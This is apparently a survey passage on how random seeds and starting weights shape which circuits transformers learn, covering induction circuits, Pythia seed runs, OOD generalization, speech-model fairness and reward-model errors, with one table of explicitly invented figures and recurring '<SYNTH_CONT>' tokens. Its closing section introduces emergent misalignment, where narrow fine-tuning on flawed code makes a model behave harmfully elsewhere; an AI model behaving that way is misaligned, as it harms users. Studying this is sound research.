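A transformer can complete a repeated string, as the Pythia models had to do, by combining two attention heads in different layers. Researchers call the second one an induction head and the pair an induction circuit. In a three-layer network, this circuit can form in three places. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained several thousand small networks and mapped which starting weights led to which circuit.

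### Three ways to copy a pattern

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains the circuit with the sequence "a b c a b", where the pattern suggests that "c" comes next. The first head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of the "c" also carries the information "preceded by b". At the final "b", the induction head attends to the position marked "preceded by b" and copies its token, "c", to the output. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works for combinations that never occurred in training.

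The heads must be in different layers because the position of the "c" has no information about the "b" until the first head copies it there. In the idealized circuit that *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes, the induction head can be in any layer after the previous-token head. With three layers and one head in each, the possible pairs are layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Each circuit has three parts, and some parts belong to two circuits.

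| Circuit | Copying the previous token | Matching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | P₁: layer 1 attends to the previous position | M₁₂: layer 2 matches the current token with what layer 1 copied | O₂: the output uses what layer 2 retrieved |
| 1–3 | P₁ | M₁₃: layer 3 matches the current token with what layer 1 copied | O₃: the output uses what layer 3 retrieved |
| 2–3 | P₂: layer 2 attends to the previous position | M₂₃: layer 3 matches the current token with what layer 2 copied | O₃ |

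### A space that training doesn't leave

A number can describe the strength of each of these seven parts. Musat and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a short list of such numbers is enough to describe the whole course of training. If a network's weights are a sum of simple actions like P₁ and M₁₂, each with some strength, then the expected gradient is a sum of the same actions, so gradient descent changes only their strengths. They call the space of these networks an invariant manifold. It has 28 coordinates for a two-layer network with one head per layer and, by the same count, 100 for the three-layer networks in their main experiment, which have about 200,000 learnable weights.

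The proof uses symmetries of the data. In these tasks, a consistent relabeling of the tokens, such as changing "a b … a" to "u v … u", gives an equally likely training sequence. Now consider the weights that determine how strongly a head makes each token attend to each other token. For 16 tokens, they form a table of 256 entries. The average gradient can't raise the entry for "a attends to a" more than the one for "u attends to u", because relabeling swaps the two entries and leaves the data as they were. The table of average gradients must therefore have the form

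G = c₁J + c₂I + c₃C,

where J has a 1 in every entry, I has a 1 wherever a token meets itself, and C has a 1 wherever a token meets its usual partner, if the language has such pairs. When the vectors that represent the tokens average to zero, the first term disappears, and two numbers replace 256. A similar argument covers positions.

Three of the assumptions concern the data:

- The pairs of associated tokens are interchangeable.
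- Each block of tokens has a random position, so the distance between blocks carries no information.
- Rare tokens get new random vectors in every sequence, so the network can't memorize them.

The other assumptions concern the network. The vectors for different tokens and positions don't overlap, and the two matrices that determine where a head attends are treated as one learnable matrix. The matrices that determine what a head copies stay fixed and write to separate parts of the network's internal state. Fixing them is the main simplification, and Musat and colleagues only sketch how to remove it. The theorem also assumes gradients averaged over all possible data, while real training uses small batches.

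The theorem is also limited to weights already in the space. It doesn't show that training moves a network with ordinary random starting weights toward that space. Musat and colleagues saw the weights of a two-layer network move closer to the space during training, but they have no proof that this must happen.

In an earlier study of a simpler case, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer network whose weights all start at zero stays in a space of 19 coordinates. Only three of these coordinates grew to any size, and together they formed an induction circuit. The networks had one head in each layer, so the circuit could form in only one place.

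### Competition that the data decide

Even in a two-layer network, an induction circuit can compete with memorization if some tokens usually appear with the same partner. Musat and colleagues separated the two solutions in one trained network by removing coordinates. With only P₁, M₁₂ and O₂ left, the network was right 75% of the time on new tokens, compared with 77% for the full network. With only the memorizing coordinate left, it was right 1% of the time on new tokens and 99% on memorized pairs.

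Memorization develops first and slows the induction circuit down, because examples that the network already gets right contribute almost no gradient. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, and v the share of the remaining queries whose partner in the sequence differs from the usual one. Once memorization works, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to about

r + (1 − r)v

of its former size. If r is 10% and v is 20%, for example, 28% of the gradient remains.

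In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) also found that the data can determine which circuit develops. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. With few chains, the networks memorized them. Above a certain number, they formed an induction head and could predict sequences from new chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between the circuits. Just above the threshold, networks generalized for a while and then switched to memorizing, so a network's strategy also depended on when training stopped.

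The induction circuit is a different case because it can form in any of three places and fit the data equally well in each. Something other than fit must therefore determine where it forms.

### A map of the winners

In their main experiment, Musat and colleagues gave three-layer networks four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, as in "a b, c d, e f, g h, e", where the answer is "f". All tokens were rare, so memorizing couldn't help. They drew the starting strengths of M₁₂ and M₂₃ independently from the range 0 to 0.6 and set every other coordinate to zero. After each training step, they removed any change outside the seven coordinates in the table above.

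The winner in each trained network is whichever of the three circuits has the lowest loss when tested alone, in a copy of the network that contains only that circuit's parts. This method always yields one winner, even if the network relies on a mixture of two circuits.

In a plot of the winners against the two starting strengths, each circuit had its own region. The 2–3 circuit's region had sharp boundaries with the other two, while the regions of the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits blended into each other. Away from a boundary, a small change in the starting strengths did not change the winner. These results are much more orderly than those from Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, where the smallest possible change to one weight led to a noticeably different network. Part of the order probably comes from confining training to seven coordinates.

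Whether a circuit won seemed to depend on more than the starting strength of its own parts. The 2–3 circuit did tend to win when its own M₂₃ started large. But a larger starting M₁₂ seemed to help the 1–3 circuit, which doesn't contain M₁₂. The 1–2 circuit seemed to need a large M₂₃ as well as a large M₁₂, although M₂₃ belongs to the competing 2–3 circuit.

Musat and colleagues suggest that overlap between the circuits explains this. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both use P₁ and do their matching in different layers, so they can grow together. A large M₁₂ probably strengthens P₁ early in training, which also helps the 1–3 circuit. The 2–3 circuit conflicts with the 1–2 circuit because it uses layer 2 to copy the previous token, while the 1–2 circuit uses that layer for matching. It conflicts with the 1–3 circuit because both do their matching in layer 3, but the 2–3 circuit matches against what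 layer 2 copied and the 1–3 circuit against what layer 1 copied. A large M₂₃ may therefore help the 1–2 circuit indirectly, by strengthening the 2–3 circuit, which hinders the 1–3 circuit.

Training curves from 12 seeds seem consistent with this account, but Musat and colleagues didn't test it directly, for instance by blocking the 2–3 circuit during training. Sharing a part also can't be enough to make two circuits cooperate, because the 1–3 and 2–3 circuits share O₃ and still have a sharp boundary between them.

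### Other races between parts of a network

Starting values predict the winner better when the competitors don't affect each other. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks that add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron ends up responding to one of 11 frequencies, where the frequency is the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. At the start, every neuron has a random mixture of all 11. For one frequency in one neuron, let a and b be the sizes of its components in the input and output weights, and D the mismatch between their phases. Early in training, with p as the modulus,

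da/dt ≈ 2p·a·b·cos D and db/dt ≈ p·a²·cos D.

The other frequencies don't appear in these equations, so each frequency grows independently. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger or has a smaller mismatch. He et al. proved that, in a simplified network with small starting weights, the frequency with the smallest mismatch almost always wins if all frequencies start at the same size.

From this we can also predict how often each frequency wins, without knowing the starting weights of any particular neuron. If the starting phases are random and the sizes equal, no frequency has an advantage, so each should win in about one neuron in 11, or about 47 of the 512 neurons in the network that He and colleagues trained.

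Induction heads are harder to predict, especially when a layer has several of them. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network with eight heads in its second layer, and all eight behaved like induction heads to some degree. When they disabled the strongest, the others compensated and accuracy stayed near 98%, so it makes little sense to name one winner in a network like this.

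Singh and colleagues also retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one of the eight heads active at a time. The head that learned fastest alone was the strongest in the full network. But the second strongest head in the full network was the third slowest alone, so even testing each head separately didn't predict the order of the rest.

### From a map to probabilities

Suppose the starting weights w₀ fully determine the winner, and let Rₘ be the region of starting weights from which circuit m wins. The probability of that circuit is then

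q(m) = P(w₀ ∈ Rₘ),

which is the share of the starting distribution that falls inside the region.

Musat and colleagues don't report the sizes of their regions, so the percentages below are invented. The square of starting strengths is divided into quarters, with "low" meaning 0 to 0.3 and "high" meaning 0.3 to 0.6.

| Starting strengths | 1–2 wins | 1–3 wins | 2–3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁₂ low, M₂₃ low | 0% | 60% | 40% |
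| M₁₂ low, M₂₃ high | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| M₁₂ high, M₂₃ low | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| M₁₂ high, M₂₃ high | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If all four quarters are equally likely, the 1–2 circuit wins in 15% of runs, the 1–3 circuit in 45% and the 2–3 circuit in 40%. If each strength instead has an 80% chance of being high, independently of the other, the circuits win in about 38%, 31% and 30% of runs, respectively. If both strengths are always low, the 1–2 circuit never wins. These win rates differ only because the starting weights are distributed differently, since the map is the same in all three cases.

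The loss basins of the BERT models might reveal a run's group partway through training, whereas a map like this would reveal it before training starts. But someone has to make the map first, and Musat and colleagues found its boundaries by training networks, not by deriving them from the theorem. They didn't report how well the map predicts new runs. It also covers only two coordinates, with all the others starting at zero. Ordinary training starts every weight at random, so even the exact areas of the map's regions wouldn't show how often each circuit wins in ordinary networks.

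### When the winner matters on unfamiliar inputs

The three induction circuits solve the task in the same way with different heads, so they could count as one mechanism in three places. Musat and colleagues didn't measure whether the resulting networks behave differently on OOD inputs. Their networks were also small and had only attention layers. They argue that the theorem extends to the other layers of a standard transformer, but they didn't map which circuit wins in a standard transformer as the starting weights vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that induction works in more complicated ways in larger models.

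*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) did connect the starting weights to OOD behavior, but for a different task. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort lists of 16 different numbers. The order of the training data was the same in every run, so only the starting weights differed. Every network learned to sort perfectly, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some still sorted perfectly and the others failed almost completely. They call the first kind "single-stage" and the second "two-stage".

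Unlike the single-stage networks, the two-stage networks could also sort much longer lists. Longer lists contain more numbers close together. In a list of 16 different numbers from 1 to 128, about 12% of the numbers have the next whole number in the list too. In a list of 64, about half do. Single-stage networks couldn't sort even short lists of consecutive numbers, but such lists are so rare in training that the failure didn't show up in ID accuracy. In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles numbers close together and the second handles larger gaps. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows its search.

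Gatmiry and colleagues changed how often each solution appeared by changing the distribution of starting weights. Of 100 networks whose starting weights had a typical size of 0.01 in both layers, 26 were two-stage. Raising the size to 0.013 in layer 2 made all 100 two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in layer 1 instead left none two-stage. The researchers suggest that the layer with larger weights develops first. If that is layer 1, it may solve the task before layer 2 becomes useful.

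The frequencies also depended on the task and the size of the network. With numbers from 1 to 64, nearly all networks were single-stage, while with numbers from 1 to 512, most were two-stage. Wider networks were more often single-stage. Changing the range of numbers or the width can therefore control the frequencies, but these results don't show which of the 100 networks at the original setting will be among the 26. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether anyone could predict this early in training.

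The single-stage solution is sometimes better than the two-stage one. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained similar networks to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on long lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often as lists get longer.

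## Ten Pythia runs with the same skill and different parts

Many seed comparisons of language models trained on ordinary text use Pythia, the model family in which Baherwani and colleagues tested copying. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained the original Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens of English text, with one run at each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of the five smallest sizes. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents. The code shuffles documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences, so the seed also changes where each sequence begins and ends.

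Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through similar stages at similar times. Simple classifiers could extract information such as parts of speech about equally well from every run's activations. The runs' answers to individual questions varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. From about step 10,000 onward, kappa was around 0.5. On a test with four options and 25% agreement by chance, two runs with that kappa would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the researchers suspect all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers.

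In two of the ten 410-million-weight runs, seeds 3 and 4, loss rose suddenly during training and final accuracy was unusually low. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their predictions also differed much more from the other runs' predictions. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from statistics of the weights, such as their variance. The two runs began to look unusual long before their accuracy fell, but a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. It is also unclear how well the method would work on other runs, because it was based on only two failures.

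### One head or several

*The price of knowing how a network computes* compares the ten runs, each with 160 million weights, on indirect-object identification. The model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Each run ranked the correct name above the other on 91% to 99% of prompts.

To find out which attention heads carry the answer, the researchers paired each prompt with a second one in which the other name is repeated, so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the output of some heads at the last word with their output on the second. The replacement succeeds if the model now prefers "John". If μ(S) is the share of 1,000 prompt pairs on which replacing the set of heads S succeeds, the circuit size is

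M = min{|S| : μ(S) > 0.9},

the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

Each model has 144 heads, and the researchers tested each head alone on all 1,000 pairs. There are too many larger sets to test every one, so they built sets one head at a time from the 24 heads with the largest average effect, keeping the four best sets at each size. They did this on 256 of the pairs, then tested the three best sets of each size on all 1,000.

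Such a search could miss a smaller set that works, so the researchers tested all 10,296 possible pairs in each of the four runs where it had found no sufficient pair, and none passed. The sizes of one, two and three for this task are therefore exact for these prompts. The size of five for the original run is only an upper limit, and the true size could be three or four. The table also gives the smallest sets found for two other tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "she" or "he" to match a name.

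| Run | Accuracy, indirect object | Success of best single head | Heads needed, indirect object | Heads found, verb agreement | Heads found, pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
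| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 (at most) | 4 | 4 |

A run's accuracy poorly predicts how many heads it needs. A run that needs few heads for one task also does not always need few for another. Seed 5 had the weakest single head for indirect objects, but needed only two heads for each of the other tasks.

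The whole numbers make the runs look more sharply divided than they are. Seed 9's best head succeeded on 88.9% of pairs, just below the 90% threshold. With a threshold of 85%, four runs would need one head instead of two. The success of the best single head varies widely, but the 90% threshold doesn't mark a natural break between kinds of network.

The count also leaves out heads that process the names earlier in the sentence, because the researchers replaced the heads' output only at the last word. So a run that needs one head by this measure doesn't do the whole task with that head alone.

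The same researchers also tested five models with the GPT-2 small design that differed only in their seeds, and all five needed two heads. One was in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. Four of the ten Pythia runs needed two heads. If each GPT-2 model had also had a 40% chance of needing two, all five would have done so only about 1% of the time. The distribution of circuit sizes therefore probably depends on the training procedure.

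### Changes during training

The number of heads also changes within a run. In the original run, accuracy on indirect objects stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found went from one head to five, changing size twelve times between the checkpoints examined. This one run covered the whole range seen among the ten finished runs, so some of the difference between seeds may depend on when training stopped.

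Across all ten runs and four tasks, the fourth being induction, there were 161 pairs of successive checkpoints where accuracy was at least 90% at both and differed by less than two points. The size of the smallest set found changed in 66 of these pairs, but the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21. Many of the changes in size may therefore come from shifts in how much each head contributes, rather than from a different head becoming the largest contributor.

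Measuring circuits on too few prompts would add false differences. The researchers took 855 cases in which none of the sets they found with one head fewer was sufficient. When they estimated success from 100 randomly chosen prompt pairs, at least one of these smaller sets appeared sufficient 12% of the time. This rose to 38% when the best smaller set was within two percentage points of the threshold.

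### What counts as the same mechanism

As with the Clock and Pizza networks, whether one head and three heads are different mechanisms depends on the standard of comparison. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
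- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other parts in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Two models can match in some of these ways but not in others. Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes by measuring the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in different seeds, around step 1,000, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. In larger models they appeared earlier and focused more strongly on the previous token. Trott measured only attention, and the bracket networks showed that an attention pattern doesn't establish what a head contributes.

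Circuits that look different can also do the same thing, even within one network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models continue a repeated string of unrelated words. They found circuits with a standard method that removes a connection between two components if doing so barely changes the model's output. They used five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and five kinds of text, which differed in how common their words were. Running the method three times on each pairing of model and text gave 75 circuits.

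The circuits for rare words had more connections than those for common words, but the models may not handle the two differently, because connections found with only one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of word returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each search finds one of many equivalent circuits.

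They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, disabling components confirmed that the two rules used different parts, and the tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The tests could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences within a single component.

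Some of the ten Pythia runs need one head and others need three. The researchers tested every head individually and, where necessary, every pair, so an arbitrary choice by the search can't explain the difference. The runs may still use the same algorithm, since three heads might each do part of what one head does in other runs. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work that found larger Pythia models use more components for indirect-object identification but follow the same algorithm.

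Bayat Makou and colleagues could try each circuit on every kind of text because all the circuits they compared were in the same network. Comparing runs with different weights takes another kind of test, and Sun and Toneva propose one that doesn't require anyone to work out the algorithm first. It makes variants of networks A and B by changing components outside their circuits, then checks whether two variants of A have more similar internal representations than a variant of A and a variant of B. It does the same starting from B. If s is the number of times that variants of the same network were closer, over n rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

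1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B use the same mechanism, variants of the same network should be closer to each other than to variants of the other network only about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

On indirect-object identification, the scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. The models within each family differed in size, so the test can treat networks with different numbers of parts as equivalent. Sun and Toneva didn't apply it to different seeds of one model. If the ten runs scored close to 1 against each other, that would suggest that they carry out the same algorithm with different numbers of heads.

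### Whether runs grow more alike

Another way to compare seeds is by their predictions for the next token, without identifying any parts. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this for five seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes. If p and q are the probabilities that two runs assign to each possible next token s after the same text, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

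KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)].

It is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and over many passages, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all runs give every token nearly the same probability, so they differ little.
- From step 16 to 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they quickly move apart as they begin to use the preceding text.
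- After step 2,000, around the time that induction heads form, the larger models slowly become more alike again.

The loss fell almost continuously, including in the third phase. Runs can improve while growing less alike if they learn different things first. For example, one run might get better at predicting recipes while another gets better at predicting legal documents.

In the last phase, larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. They may have underestimated the effect of size, because their five seeds at the largest size included seed 3, one of the two unusual runs, which appears in four of the ten pairs.

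The runs' predictions converged for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but for rare words they ended further apart than they began. Training includes fewer examples of rare words, so it constrains those predictions less.

Runs can also have a similar overall organization. *Embryology of a Language Model* examines four seeds of a model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. For each token in a text, the researchers measured how changes to each head's weights related to changes in the prediction of that token, then drew a map that placed tokens with similar measurements close together. The same kinds of token, such as word beginnings and repeated patterns, appeared in similar parts of the map for every seed, and the maps developed similarly. The comparison is mostly visual, and the mapping method can distort distances. The maps also might not show whether one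 head or three did a particular job.

### Behavior on unfamiliar questions

Runs can therefore be equally good at identifying indirect objects while using different parts, but the circuit analysis doesn't show whether those runs also behave differently on OOD inputs. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides separate evidence on OOD behavior, including for the same ten runs.

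Yang and Park's main experiment used 278 small transformers, pretrained with different seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a number, so the networks had to infer its location. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to compute the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The OOD test examples combined cities from both regions.

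The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 runs, 216 scored no higher than 20.5%, which the researchers treat as failure, and only 15 reached 30%. The distribution looks more like a long upper tail than two separate groups. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen runs with ten seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in OOD accuracy. A good run's starting weights did not reliably help when combined with another run's data order, nor did its data order when combined with another run's starting weights.

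To test whether internal representations caused the difference, the researchers used distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. Two poor runs trained to imitate a good run's activations in the fifth of six layers reached 28% and 27% after fine-tuning. When trained to imitate only its output, they stayed at about 7%. A network's internal representations can therefore affect how it generalizes later, even when the difference barely shows in its current behavior.

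The good runs were hard to identify in advance. The tenth of runs with the lowest pretraining loss included only 2 of the best 15. A simple classifier that predicted the answer from each network's activations before fine-tuning was a better guide. The tenth of runs where it was most accurate included 7 of the 15.

For the Pythia models, Yang and Park invented 400 people and taught each model which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. They also gave it example questions about which country a person lived in, but only for 240 of the people. The OOD test used the same question for the other 160. After identical fine-tuning, the ten runs with 160 million weights scored between 21% and 32%, and the ten with 410 million weights scored between 30% and 54%.

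The spread among the smaller models could be mostly noise. With one question per person and independent errors, ten equally good networks scoring around 26% would typically span about 11 points, as these did. For the larger models, such noise would give a range of about 12 points, but the observed range was 24. Differences among the larger models also persisted across four fine-tuning seeds, with one run averaging 28% and another 37%.

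Distillation worked in these models too. The worst of the smaller runs averaged 22% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40% when it also imitated another run's activations in a late layer. Keeping its activations in that layer close to their original values instead raised the average only to 26%. Imitating an early layer did no better than this control. A run that is a good source of representations doesn't always generalize well itself. One of the two larger runs that served as sources scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 48% when a penalty kept its activations from changing too quickly.

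Yang and Park tested a different task and didn't count the heads each run uses for indirect objects, so their results don't show whether the runs that need one head generalize differently from those that need three.

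## Seed effects in fine-tuned large models

Yang and Park fine-tuned models with up to 410 million weights. Ginjala and colleagues used a bigger one, Granite-Speech-2B, in which a language model with about two billion weights transcribes speech. Its six runs had nearly equal word error rates (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) on audiobooks, but their rates on Common Voice differed by up to 8.57 percentage points.

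The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. With six runs, this has a 1 in 6 chance of happening even if the two error rates are unrelated, so it doesn't show that doing better on familiar speech makes a model worse on other speech. But choosing the run with the best audiobook score would have meant choosing the worst one for Common Voice.

### Six versions of a speech model

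In Granite-Speech-2B, an encoder analyzes the sound, a projector compresses the encoder's output into a shorter sequence of tokens, and a language model turns those tokens into text. Ginjala and colleagues trained only the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model using LoRA, about 53 million weights in all. Each run made one pass through 460 hours of audiobooks.

Every run began with the same released values for the trainable weights, because randomly initialized projectors led to fluent transcripts unrelated to the audio. With the starting weights fixed, most of the spread between seeds remained even without dropout, so the order of the recordings is probably its main source. Freezing either the projector or the added weights left at least 61% of the seed-to-seed standard deviation on the main fairness measure, so the spread doesn't come from just one of these trained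 parts.

Error rates vary more across seeds on Common Voice partly because its recordings are harder, but most of the increase seems to come from the change of source. To account for difficulty, the researchers divided the standard deviation across seeds by the mean error rate. The result was 1.1% for easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% for harder ones and 18.6% for Common Voice.

They also checked how much of the variation was evaluation noise by resampling the test recordings with replacement many times and recalculating one run's error rate each time. For Black speakers in Fair-Speech, a test set with information about the speakers, the middle 95% of these error rates spanned 1.76 points, while the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. This comparison understates the difference, because six results that varied only by sampling noise of that size would typically span about 1.1 points.

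A second check used a larger set of accented speech, with 8,998 recordings instead of 2,333. The noise interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates became nine times narrower, partly because the smallest accent group in the original set had only 51 recordings. The standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. If that variation had been mostly noise, the extra test data would have reduced it much more.

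### Error rates for different groups of speakers

The seed also changed how unequal the error rates were between groups of speakers. The main measure was the normalized gap,

(w_max − w_min) / W,

where w_max and w_min are the highest and lowest group error rates and W is the overall error rate. If one group has an error rate of 16%, another has 10% and the overall rate is 12%, the gap is 0.5.

Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with the effect of a design choice, the degree to which the projector compresses the audio. They trained nine models, one for every combination of three seeds and three compression levels. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8%. For the gaps between genders and between age groups, compression accounted for about 90% and the seed for less than 10%. The researchers had decided in advance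 to use the ethnicity gap as their main measure only if the seed mattered substantially more than compression, so it isn't a typical example.

A gap between groups can also change just because a run is worse overall. This explains nearly all the seed variation in one measure of inequality between accents, which closely tracked the overall error rate (correlation 0.94). The ethnicity gap had a correlation of only 0.31 with that rate, and adjusting for it left 81% of the gap's seed variance.

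Studies that compare the fairness of two systems after training each one once can mistake seed variation for a real difference. The ethnicity gap had a standard deviation of 0.108 across seeds, so the difference between two runs of the same system has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.108 ≈ 0.15. The gaps of two systems would have to differ by about twice that, or 0.30, for seed variation to be an unlikely explanation. This threshold is uncertain because it is based on six runs.

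### An in-distribution baseline

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. They tested the models only on in-distribution data, so the results are only a baseline for how much fine-tuned models vary on such data.

The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points for recognizing duplicate questions and 0.16 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. But it was 12 points on MultiRC, where the model judges proposed answers to questions about a passage, and 18 points on one version of RTE, a small entailment task.

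Failed runs probably account for most of the largest spreads. On MultiRC, the models accepted an average of 68% of the correct answers, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Four ordinary runs that accepted about 85% of the correct answers and one that rejected every answer would give almost exactly these figures. The other version of RTE had nearly the same number of training examples, but its standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The researchers used half the step size for that version, which may have prevented failures.

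On the four most stable of the larger tasks, two runs gave the same answer to between 95% and 98% of the questions. On one of these tasks, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, each run was wrong about 15% of the time but two runs disagreed only 5% of the time, so the runs shared most of their mistakes, as the hundred BERT models did on MNLI.

### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its responses. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

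1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes. At each size, they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy on each task with five seeds. Two tasks used human preferences, one about summaries and the other about helpful answers. For the third, the models learned from labeled examples to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. The table gives mean accuracy on held-out data, with the standard deviation over the 25 models in brackets.

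| Size | Summary quality | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| 770 million weights | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| 3 billion weights | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |

The reward models had closely matched in-distribution accuracy. To test them in use, the researchers had a language model write up to 64 responses to a prompt and a reward model pick the best. For both tasks based on human preferences, two reward models with different pretraining seeds usually picked different responses from the same set of 16. This alone isn't strong evidence that the reward models use different strategies, because several responses may be almost equally good.

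Other reward models' scores for the chosen response are more informative. A reward model nearly always overrates its own choice, because errors that raise a response's score also make it more likely to be chosen. If all 16 responses are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be about 1.8 standard deviations too high on average. A second reward model with independent errors would not overrate the same response, but one that shares the first model's errors would.

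Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model chose a response, other reward models with the same pretraining seed scored it considerably higher than those with a different pretraining seed did. Some of the errors must therefore come from pretraining. Similarly, models in the MultiBERTs experiment disagreed more on HANS when they had different pretraining seeds.

As training with a reward model changed a language model's responses, reward models agreed even less about how to rank them. Agreement fell most when only a weak penalty kept the language model close to its original behavior. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one.

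Averaging the scores of five reward models, or combining them more cautiously, reduced the problem, especially when the five had different pretraining seeds. Neither method could correct errors that all five shared, so language models trained for factual consistency still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Changing the seed doesn't reveal a mistake that every run makes, as with passives in the BERT experiment.

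### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security flaws, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for it in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, using two seeds for all but one model.

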